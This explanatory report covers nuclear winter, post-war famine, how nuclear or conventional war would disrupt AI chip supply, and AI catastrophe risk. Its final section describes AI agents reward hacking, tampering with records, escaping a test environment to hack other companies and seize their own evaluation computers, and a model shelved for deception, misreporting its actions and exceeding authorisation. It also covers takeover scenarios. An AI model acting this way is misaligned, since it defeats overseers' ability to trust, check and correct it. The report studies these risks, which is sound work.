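No firestorm formed in the main simulations by Reisner's group at Los Alamos. Critics took this as a sign that the model could not reproduce the firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima. The group then ran a case with about 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre, at least 35 times the American average, and a firestorm formed, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second. Only about a tenth of the fuel burned, perhaps because oxygen had reached only the outer ring of the fire when the simulation ended.

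**How high the smoke rises.** Even in that firestorm, only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, roughly a tenth of the share that Toon's group expects. Part of the gap may be because the simulation covered only hours, while smoke can take days to climb. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot with it. Scientists observed this after large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. Those fires put an estimated 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot into the air, and their smoke rose high into the stratosphere and lasted for months. They are the best direct evidence for nuclear winter, but they produced less than a hundredth of the soot in even the smallest war that Toon's colleagues usually model. Moisture makes the outcome harder to predict, because water vapour condensing in the column releases heat that lifts the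 smoke but also forms rain that washes soot out.

Neither group's estimate is a safe default. Reisner's probably understates the soot from dense districts full of wood, plastic and fuel, and ending the simulation early biases it downwards. Toon's probably overstates the soot from a real war, because it relies on a rough link between population and fuel and assumes that attackers would aim at city centres. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, points out that independent scientists cannot easily settle the matter by repeating the Los Alamos work, because its data and code are hard to obtain. Jehn, who works with a charity that studies how to feed people after global disasters, also criticises the other side's evidence, because a few researchers produced most of the nuclear winter studies and many of those studies share the same underlying climate data. Published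 views on city fires run from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

The National Academies committee did not choose between the two estimates, run its own models or predict the outcome of any war. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is especially large for fires and human behaviour, and it recommended that several teams run the same cases through different models. It also criticised the scenarios used in earlier studies. Many involved tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and some had a country fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more plausible. Toon said in October 2026 that no American federal agency had started a research programme in response.

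A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is studying the same questions, along with fallout, which the American committee was not asked to cover. The General Assembly created the panel in December 2024 and expects its report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel had published no findings by November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described its assessment as still under way.

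### From cooling to famine

Once researchers assume a quantity of soot, they can model the cooling with more confidence, because the physics of sunlight and temperature is fairly well understood. Volcanoes provide a partial check on these models. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere cooled the world enough to ruin harvests in New England and Europe. Soot absorbs more sunlight than those droplets, though, and the largest war scenarios involve a far greater shock to the climate.

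The most detailed famine study is by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022). They fed six quantities of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, into a climate model and used the results to drive a crop model and a fishery model. The crop model covered maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and they applied its average losses to other crops. In each case they assumed that the war lasted a week in May and that people ate all stored food before the end of the first year. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year.

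With 5 million tonnes of soot, temperatures over cropland fell by up to 1.5°C, and the four crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That would exceed any drop in world harvests since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes, the loss reached about 50%. With 150 million tonnes, cropland cooled by almost 15°C at the worst point, and crop calories fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up for the loss, since wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

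How many people would starve depends heavily on how survivors used the remaining food. Xia and colleagues calculated a best case in which people shared food equally across the world, ate all the edible crops that now go to animals, and wasted nothing at home. After 47 million tonnes of soot, each person would have about 2,380 kilocalories a day, slightly more than people ate on average in 2010. After 150 million tonnes, each would have about 1,080. They treat 1,911 as enough for an underweight person to keep working and 1,145 as roughly what a body uses at rest. If the food supply fell in a straight line between the two cases, it would reach 1,911 kilocalories per person at about 84 million tonnes. These measures could in principle prevent mass starvation below that amount of soot, but well above it people would also need new sources of food.

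The study's best-known numbers come from a much harsher scenario, in which all international food trade stops and each country gives half of its animal feed to people and the other half to livestock. Within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 kilocalories a day and everyone else receives nothing. On these assumptions, about 2.5 billion of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion would have no food by the end of the second year if the war produced 47 million tonnes of soot, and 5.3 billion would have none if it produced 150 million tonnes.

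Much of the predicted famine in the smaller wars therefore comes from the end of trade. In the study's comparison case, where trade stops in a year of normal harvests, countries could feed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5-million-tonne war, though that scenario assumes people also eat half the animal feed.

The model may overstate the famine because it also assumes that farmers do not switch to hardier crops and that nobody produces food without sunlight. But it leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through, all of which could make the famine worse. Except for the smallest case, each result comes from a single run of one climate model.

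A study by Rivers and colleagues (2024) was much more hopeful. According to Jehn's summary, continued trade, rapid changes to farming and large-scale food aid could prevent most of the famine deaths and perhaps all of them. Possible measures include moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, farming seaweed, and growing protein from microbes in tanks. This is physically possible, but governments would have to cooperate quickly just after a nuclear war. In the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock led exporting countries to restrict sales. Jehn found almost no research on how to keep trade going after a nuclear war.

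### Three sizes of war

The National Academies proposed standard scenarios for researchers, and The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb* identifies who fights in each. The table pairs three of them with the nearest cases from the famine study by Xia and colleagues. The match is loose because all the warheads in that study hit urban targets. The last column divides the study's soot figures by 68, the factor by which the two groups' rates differ, to give a rough idea of what the Los Alamos results would imply.

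| War | Scenario | Nearest famine cases | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Soot at the Los Alamos rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional: India and Pakistan | 150 warheads | 100–250 warheads of 15 kilotons, 5–16 million tonnes of soot | 27–52 million | 0.26–0.93 billion | 0.07–0.24 million tonnes |
| Limited great-power exchange: United States and China | 400 warheads | 250–500 warheads of 100 kilotons, 37–47 million tonnes | 127–164 million | 2.1–2.5 billion | 0.5–0.7 million tonnes |
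| Large-scale: United States and Russia | 2,000 warheads | 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 2.2 million tonnes |

A regional nuclear war could easily kill more than 10 million people, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe, even without any effect on the climate. If Toon's group is right about soot, the war's effects would also spread far beyond the region. In the Exeter simulation, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C on average in the first year and Russia by about 5°C, and the climate disruption lasted around six years. Most of the world would still have functioning cities and industries, so a war like this would be more likely to delay the future Musk describes than to prevent it.

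The middle case has the weakest evidence. Its famine figures come from simulated attacks on Indian and Pakistani cities, because Xia and colleagues did not model a war between the United States and China. In a real exchange of 400 warheads, many might hit missile fields, ports and air bases, which would produce much less soot. Even so, the war would involve the two leading AI powers and could wreck the trade that most other countries depend on.

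Full use of both arsenals is hard to define. The famine study's 4,400 warheads are more than the roughly 4,000 that all nuclear powers together keep on missiles or at bomber bases, and in the study they hit France, Germany, Japan, Britain and China as well as the United States and Russia. An exchange of 2,000 warheads on military and urban targets would probably produce well under 150 million tonnes of soot, even on Toon's assumptions, though a longer war could draw on warheads now in storage. At the Los Alamos rate, even 4,400 warheads would put less soot into the stratosphere than Xia's smallest case. The main danger outside the target countries would then be the collapse of trade and industry.

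### Why most analysts do not expect extinction

The climate scientist Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter with Alan Robock and Georgiy Stenchikov, guessed that if a nuclear war produced 150 million tonnes of soot, the chance of human extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. He did not derive this range from a model.

A low number is plausible because the Southern Hemisphere is mostly ocean, which holds heat, so it would cool less than the northern continents. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australia's main crops and sea fish together yielded 24% more in the second year of the worst case than in normal conditions. This result depends on spring wheat growing better in a cooler Australia and assumes farmers still have fuel and fertiliser. New Zealand also suffered less than most countries. Even if the harvests were far worse than the model predicts,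 they could feed millions of people.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched whether a collapse of civilisation could lead to extinction, gives several reasons to expect that humanity would survive. If 99.99% of today's population of about 8.2 billion died, 820,000 people would remain, far more than a species needs to continue. Humans also survived ice ages with only stone tools. The survivors of a nuclear war would have seeds, metal, books and people who remembered how things worked, and the goods left behind by the dead would give them time to learn to farm and make tools.

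Rodriguez also argues that the survivors' fates would become less closely linked as they scattered. If 100 isolated groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 0.003%. A nuclear winter weakens this argument because it would affect every group at once. It also weakens the idea of a grace period, at least for food, because the world stores roughly nine months' worth and billions of hungry people would eat most of it before they died. But the cold would be less severe in some places, and humanity would go extinct only if every group died out.

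Toon compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species. He calls the impact physically similar but more extreme. The comparison is a good reason to take the risk of mass death seriously, but many small mammals survived the impact, and humans can store food and light fires, which those mammals could not.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

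Humanity could survive and still lose its industrial civilisation. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about ten years of 1945, but they had outside help, intact trading partners and normal harvests. After a full-scale nuclear war, the countries best able to help would themselves be devastated. There is no historical example of recovery from a worldwide industrial collapse.

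If output per person fell by 90% and then grew at 5% a year, as in a fast-growing poor country today, it would regain its old level in about 47 years. Recovery would take 116 years at 2% a year, and about 2,300 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the pace of most of history before the industrial revolution. So the delay depends mainly on whether the survivors keep enough industry to grow quickly.

Several things could prevent recovery. Studies that Jehn reviews suggest that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other farm supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. Deeper frost could break water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and long blackouts could stop the pumps and refrigerators that cities depend on. Modern industry also relies on thousands of specialised suppliers, so even a country with undamaged factories might be unable to make medicines,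 tractors or computer chips if it lacked a few imported parts.

If production fell far enough for people to lose industrial skills, rebuilding industry could be harder than building it the first time, because earlier generations have already dug up much of the coal and oil near the surface. Survivors would have advantages the people of 1750 lacked, including scrap metal, dams and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines work. It is unclear how far these would make up for the missing fuel, and nobody has tested this on any useful scale.

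The environment might not fully recover on a human timescale either. Most nuclear winter simulations stop after 15 to 20 years because large climate models need so much computing power. Some results suggest that the oceans could settle into a different state that outlasts the soot, and one study predicts a mass extinction of other species. Oman's range does not cover any of these ways in which people could survive but suffer a permanent loss, and there is no comparably informed estimate of how likely they are.

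## What would a nuclear war do to AI development?

A nuclear war between great powers would probably halt the growth of AI for years, mainly by cutting off the supply of new chips. It would be less likely to erase people's knowledge of how to build AI or destroy every copy of the models they have trained. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might leave most of the industry running, while a conventional war over Taiwan could stop most AI chip production.

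### What advanced AI needs and where it is

The most capable AI models run on specialised chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how these chips are made. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design them, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC joins each chip to high-bandwidth memory, an especially fast type made mostly by two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and an American one, Micron.

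Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Each takes about 18 months to build, according to the think tank MacroPolo. ASML depends on mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources from San Diego.

China has a separate supply chain, because American export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, but its output is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

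Some of these inputs have far more slack than others. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to chips. But Epoch AI found that they used only about 12% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and laptops. After a war, a government could order a surviving phone-chip plant to make AI chips, but it would find hardly any spare packaging plants.

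Most of the finished chips go to the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The next largest are Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

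The construction boom also depends on working financial markets. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. In June, the five largest American cloud companies were on course to spend more on construction and equipment by the third quarter than their operations brought in. A war that frightened lenders could therefore stop projects even at undamaged sites.

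People may be the hardest input to replace. When TSMC built its first plant in Arizona, it had to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Few researchers know how to train the largest models, and many of them live around San Francisco.

### A regional nuclear war

India and Pakistan have none of the factories described above. The regional war from the previous section, with about 150 warheads, could kill tens of millions of people and still leave TSMC, ASML, the memory makers and the American data centres untouched. The industry would lose the data centres that American and Indian companies are building in India, and many engineers, because a large share of the world's chip designers work there.

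The indirect damage would depend on how much soot the war put into the atmosphere and how badly it disrupted trade. Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all their fuel and much of their food. If exporting countries hoarded grain, or insurers stopped covering ships in the Indian Ocean, chip plants there could lose power or workers even in a mild nuclear winter. Governments might also divert electricity and money from data centres to more urgent needs.

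The war with Iran is a weak comparison. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power, although it could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf. This suggests the industry can absorb some regional shocks. But a nuclear exchange that cooled the whole Northern Hemisphere would be far larger, and nobody has tested the supply chain against anything like it. A delay to AI development of a few months to two years seems plausible if trade recovers, and a much longer one if it does not.

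### A limited war between the United States and China

A nuclear exchange between the United States and China would most likely grow out of a war over Taiwan, so TSMC's main plants there might stop before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Memory makers would also be in danger, since Samsung's largest chip complex is in Pyeongtaek, the same South Korean city as Camp Humphreys, the largest American base overseas. ASML's light sources come from San Diego, one of the US Navy's main ports.

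Most American data centres would probably survive an attack on missile fields, ports and air bases, but many might have no reliable power. Their owners would still have chips but couldn't get more. China's data centres would be in a similar position, and its chip industry, already small, would lose its foreign suppliers.

Trained models would be much harder to destroy. A model is a large file of numbers, and a company that serves customers from several regions keeps copies in each. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for anyone to download, so copies exist all over the world. These models are not far behind the best closed ones. On skills related to hacking, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Published papers also describe the main training methods,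 although the leading companies keep many details secret.

Some large data centres are in countries that might stay out of the war. Epoch AI projected that by October 2026 a site at Nusajaya in Malaysia would have the computing power of 490,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022. That is about as much as the largest data centre in the world had in February 2026. Epoch AI also projected that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates would have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December. Indonesia and Portugal have smaller sites. A company or government with one of these sites and a good open-weight model could keep doing serious AI research.

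The delay would depend mainly on how long it took to rebuild chip production elsewhere. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three years from groundbreaking to full production, in peacetime, with every supplier working and Taiwanese experts on hand. After this war, builders would have to contend with damaged ports, missing suppliers and perhaps no Taiwanese engineers. A delay of five to fifteen years is a reasonable guess, but only a guess.

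### A large-scale war between the United States and Russia

A war that used 2,000 warheads would put most of the world's AI computing power at risk, because most of it is in the United States. Some sites are close to obvious military targets. Google has data centres in and around Omaha, Nebraska, near the headquarters of the command that runs America's nuclear forces. In the Netherlands, ASML's headquarters is about 35 kilometres from Volkel, an air base widely reported to store American nuclear bombs.

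If the war stayed out of Asia, chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea could survive intact. A much larger war elsewhere might therefore do less damage to these factories than a limited one between the United States and China. But TSMC would lose most of its customers, along with American chip-design software, European machines and the technicians who service them. Engineers could keep the plants running for a while on spare parts, and might eventually find substitutes for some imports.

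That assumes they had enough to eat. If Toon's group is right about soot, the previous section's famine figures would apply to East Asia as well, and few governments would spend electricity on training models. If the Los Alamos rate is right, the region might escape the worst of the cold but still suffer from the collapse of trade. Either way, AI would recover no faster than industry in general, which could take decades, or far longer if the survivors lost their industrial skills.

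### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere would kill nobody directly but could damage electrical equipment across a continent. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose from the air below, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which creates a powerful burst of radio waves. This first pulse, which lasts less than a millionth of a second, can damage electronics. A slower pulse, lasting minutes, drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that connect them. An explosion 400 kilometres above the middle of the United States would be within line of sight of nearly all the mainland.

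The direct evidence of how high-altitude nuclear explosions affect electrical equipment comes mostly from 1962. In July that year, an American test called Starfish Prime put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. In October, a Soviet test over Kazakhstan disabled hundreds of kilometres of telephone line and reportedly started a fire at a power station. Both tests happened before microchips were in common use, so they are a poor guide to what would happen to modern equipment.

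Experts disagree sharply about what a pulse would do today. A commission set up by the US Congress warned of blackouts lasting months or years, and in 2008 its chairman agreed that an estimate that up to 90% of Americans would die was in the right range. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, concluded in 2019 that one explosion could black out several states but not the whole country. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities had protected their equipment against the fast pulse. Peter Pry, who had directed the commission's staff, rejected the study as far too optimistic.

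For AI, the dispute is more about electricity than chips. Metal cabinets and walls give servers some protection, but power supplies and cooling controls are more exposed because they are attached to long cables. If the transformers failed, the chips could remain undamaged until the grid returned, since chips barely wear out when idle. Utilities already often wait two years or more for a large transformer, and after an attack every utility in the country would want one. Colossus 2 has its own gas turbines, but they would help only if the gas pipelines kept working.

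### A fleet of chips with no replacements

To illustrate a halt in chip production, suppose that all the world's AI chips survive a war, that nobody makes any more, and that a fifth of those remaining fail each year. The failure rate is an assumption. Suppose also that computing capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year without the war. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to capacity have grown at that rate since 2024, and that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year it measured.

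| Years without new chips | Surviving capacity (pre-war = 1) | Capacity without the war | Surviving capacity as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 6.3 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 15.6 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 97.7 | 0.3% |

After five years, a third of the original fleet would still work, only about one three-hundredth of what the world would otherwise have had.

The true failure rate of AI chips is unclear. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that implied about 9% a year, but Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* quotes an unnamed Google architect who says heavily used chips last three years at most. However, the blogger Sean Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip first sold in 2020. Companies often replace chips because better ones exist, and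 that reason would disappear if nobody was making better ones.

The failure rate also matters less than it seems to, because nearly all the lost capacity would be chips that were never made. At 9% a year, 62% of the fleet would survive for five years instead of 33%, but that would still be only 0.6% of the capacity expected without a war.

If growth resumed at the old rate, making up for each year of failures would take about three months (ln(1.25) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.24 years). A five-year halt would therefore delay any given level of capacity by about 6.2 years. This estimate is optimistic about recovery, because factories would restart slowly. It may also overstate the war's effect, since shortages of electricity or money could have slowed growth in peacetime too.

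Even a large loss of chips would be temporary if the factories survived. When computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. One year of production at the pre-war rate would replace about as much capacity as the fleet had lost in four years.

AI progress could continue during the halt. Companies could move chips from serving customers to research, and better methods can get more from the same hardware. Someone who thinks superintelligence mainly requires new ideas will expect a shorter delay than someone who thinks it requires a hundred times more computing power.

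### A conventional war over Taiwan

A war without nuclear weapons could also stop the AI build-out, because so much of it depends on Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war between the United States and China over the island in which neither side uses nuclear weapons or strikes the other's homeland. In the first year, the war costs about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, more than the financial crisis of 2007–2009 or the pandemic. GDP falls by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea.

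Losing Taiwan's plants would remove 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. If trade and shipping were also disrupted, production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75% in the model. A blockade without a wider war would cut it by 60%. These figures assume that output falls in line with the supply of chips, so stockpiles could reduce the losses. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP.

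Once packaging stopped, deliveries to AI companies would end within months. Packaging takes place about eight weeks before a finished AI chip ships, according to Epoch AI. An invader might not gain much from capturing the plants. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies that rely on chips looked for ways to cope with the disruption from a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan, and found almost no good short-term options.

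More hopefully, if Taiwan makes 62% of cutting-edge logic chips, other countries make 38%, about three times the share that AI used in 2025. Governments could in principle divert those plants to AI, but engineers would have to redesign the chips for a different manufacturer's process, which usually takes a year or more, and someone would have to build new packaging plants. Samsung's and Intel's factories also rely on materials from Taiwan.

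Production of the humanoid robots in Musk's forecast would suffer too. Their motors need powerful magnets, most of which come from China. Bloomberg Economics left the loss of magnets and critical minerals out of its estimates. A fall in the stock market could also be worse than it estimated, because American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI.

So a conventional war could make a forecast for 2036 wrong. If war stopped the supply of new chips from 2030 to 2034, the calculation above gives a delay of about five years. A conventional war is also much more likely than a nuclear war between great powers. Experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, while the previous estimate for a great-power nuclear catastrophe over ten years was about 1%. The figures are not directly comparable, because an invasion might not bring in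 the United States, and Bloomberg Economics considers a full-scale war unlikely for now. But the gap is large enough that a conventional war over Taiwan seems more likely than a nuclear war to delay the age of abundance.

However, it would leave most of the world's data centres, universities and food supply intact, which makes a permanent loss much less likely. The argument for putting nuclear war first is stronger if the war would delay AI by decades than if it would delay AI by a few years.

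### Hedges in space

Musk's companies are working on two projects that could, in theory, put some AI or some people beyond the reach of a war on Earth. One is to build data centres in orbit. His reason is the shortage of electricity outside China, not safety. He told The Economist that once these data centres solve the shortage, chips will be the limit again.

An orbital data centre would need those chips from Earth, along with rockets to launch them and ground stations to send and receive data. Technicians can replace broken chips on the ground, but in orbit, as *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* points out, every failure permanently reduces capacity once the spares run out. If about 4% of chips failed permanently each year, the paper's central estimate, half would still work after 17 years, but satellites in low orbits usually run out of fuel well before then.

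Computers in orbit would not be safe in a nuclear war either. The Starfish Prime nuclear test left a belt of radiation around the Earth that disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. One or two similar explosions could ruin a large investment in orbital computing.

The other project is a settlement on the Moon or Mars. Musk considers a Mars settlement self-sufficient if it would survive after ships from Earth stopped coming. It would have to make its own food, air, medicines, machine parts and chips, and no single country on Earth can currently make chips entirely on its own. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come only about every 26 months, and nobody lives there yet. A self-sufficient settlement by 2036 is very unlikely, so Mars cannot protect Musk's forecast from a nuclear war, though it might help humanity survive a later one.

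### Who would resume AI development

The survivors of a nuclear war would eventually return to building AI, unless civilisation never recovered, but they might do so in a worse world. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI and catastrophic risks, argues that the larger danger from a nuclear war comes from its indirect effects. Countries could stop cooperating, liberal democracy could weaken, and governments could release other weapons, including biological ones.

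The aftermath of a nuclear war could make advanced AI more dangerous. A treaty to limit risky AI systems requires governments to trust one another's promises, or at least to admit inspectors, which would be hard for countries that had just destroyed each other's cities. A government that had survived by ruling through emergency powers might keep them, and AI could help it do so indefinitely. An engineered disease could kill people in countries the bombs had spared, which would remove some of the places most able to rebuild.

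The philosopher William MacAskill said on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* that it was quite plausible that a nuclear war would matter most in the very long run because of its effect on whose values shape the civilisation that returns, more than because of the chance of extinction. He is concerned, among other things, about whether liberal democracies or an authoritarian state would develop AI as capable as people.

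The effect would depend on which countries fought. If the United States and Russia destroyed each other and China stayed out, China would have the largest surviving stock of AI chips, its own chip industry and a huge supply of electricity, so it would probably lead the recovery of AI. After a war between the United States and China, the recovery might be led by Europe, Japan, South Korea or India, most of which are democracies. A nuclear war would therefore not consistently favour authoritarian government, although fear and shortages might push any country towards it.

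The two world wars had different political aftermaths, so they don't show which kind would follow a nuclear war. The First World War was followed by fascism in Italy and Germany and a communist dictatorship in Russia. After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations, and West Germany and Japan became stable democracies. But the winners of that war included powerful democracies with intact economies, and a full-scale nuclear war might leave none.

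One of the two main replies to Shulman and MacAskill is that a delay could be useful because it would give researchers more time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. This depends on whether safety research would survive better than the rest of the field. Much of it takes place in the same companies and cities as other AI research, and researchers need chips to study large models. They could still learn a lot from existing models during a long halt in chip production. But a government rebuilding after a war might be unwilling to proceed cautiously, especially if it thought AI would speed up recovery or protect it from a rival.

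The other reply is that values matter, but preventing nuclear war is a roundabout way to influence them. People who care about which values guide advanced AI can work on that directly, by influencing how companies train it and how governments control it. Sceptics also suspect that when research lowers the estimated chance of extinction from famine, advocates of preventing nuclear war tend to shift their argument to effects that nobody can measure.

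That is a good reason for caution about Shulman's and MacAskill's conclusions, since no one has evidence about how values would change after a nuclear war. But the advice to work directly on AI is about where an extra hour or dollar would do the most good, and it does not make the war's effects any smaller. The companies and laws that had made AI safer over the years could disappear in the same week as the chip plants, and whoever resumed AI development would not have to follow their example.

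## How could AI itself prevent the good outcome, and how likely is that thought to be?

AI could kill enough people to end any prospect of abundance. It could also produce everything Musk promised and still leave most people without control over their future or a share of the goods. Estimates of a deadly or irreversible AI catastrophe range from about 0.1% by 2100 to more than 10% within ten years. Hardly anyone has estimated the chance of abundance that leaves most people without control or a share.

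### Loss of control to misaligned systems

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano explained how misalignment could end in an AI takeover. Christiano helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces the lectures.

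In his account, the trouble starts with training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to get them, sometimes by cheating and lying. Developers can penalise the cheating they notice, but some models then learn to cheat less noticeably. Meanwhile, companies are handing AI research over to AI. If that works, each improvement speeds up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. People would soon struggle to follow the work and have to rely on some AI systems to check others.

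Christiano thinks there could be billions of AI systems four years from now that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Such systems could hack computers, manipulate people, create new weapons and take over robots. If their goals conflicted with human oversight, they might overpower any government that tried to stop them.

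There is good evidence for the early steps. OpenAI lost control of its models during a security test in July 2026. Two of them escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, took part. They were cheating to get a good mark on the test and tampered with records, according to Christiano in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). They ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation.

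OpenAI later disclosed other incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and targeted the websites of two American government agencies. The company also found more than 50 cases of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their AI tools also carried out hacks.

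On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

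The decision is partly reassuring, because the tests caught the problem and the company gave up a launch. But such tests work only while models are bad at hiding what they do. OpenAI plans to build later models on the same base and reward them for the correct behaviour during training. That may fix the fault or produce the better-hidden cheating that Christiano describes. OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

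The later steps are still conjecture. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely, which 80,000 Hours lists as the main differences between the attack and a takeover attempt. A sceptic can reasonably argue that cheating on a test is a long way from overthrowing a government. Christiano answers that far more capable systems may arrive within a year, which leaves little time to find out how far AI still is from a takeover.

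A successful AI takeover might not stop the data centres and robot factories, since the AI systems would need them too, but the goods they produced might not go to people. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during the transition, or soon afterwards if nobody kept the environment habitable. Even if everyone survived, people could no longer correct the systems in charge, so the loss would be permanent.

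### Misuse for biological or cyber attack

People could also deliberately use AI as a weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists this and loss of control as experts' two broad worries. Few people have the expertise to make a dangerous pathogen. A capable model could supply much of that expertise to a small group, though they would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to release the pathogen. The disease would then spread by itself, so a handful of people could do as much damage as a war.

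There is little public evidence on how close this is. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus. But they had training and equipment that most would-be attackers lack, so their success is weak evidence about what an amateur could do.

Evidence on hacking is much stronger. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limits its most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. An attacker with a similar model could break into the systems that run power grids, hospitals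 or banks and do damage faster than engineers could repair it. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix the flaws first, though old equipment is slow to update.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2024 nuclear survey, asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about such harms. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Participants most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

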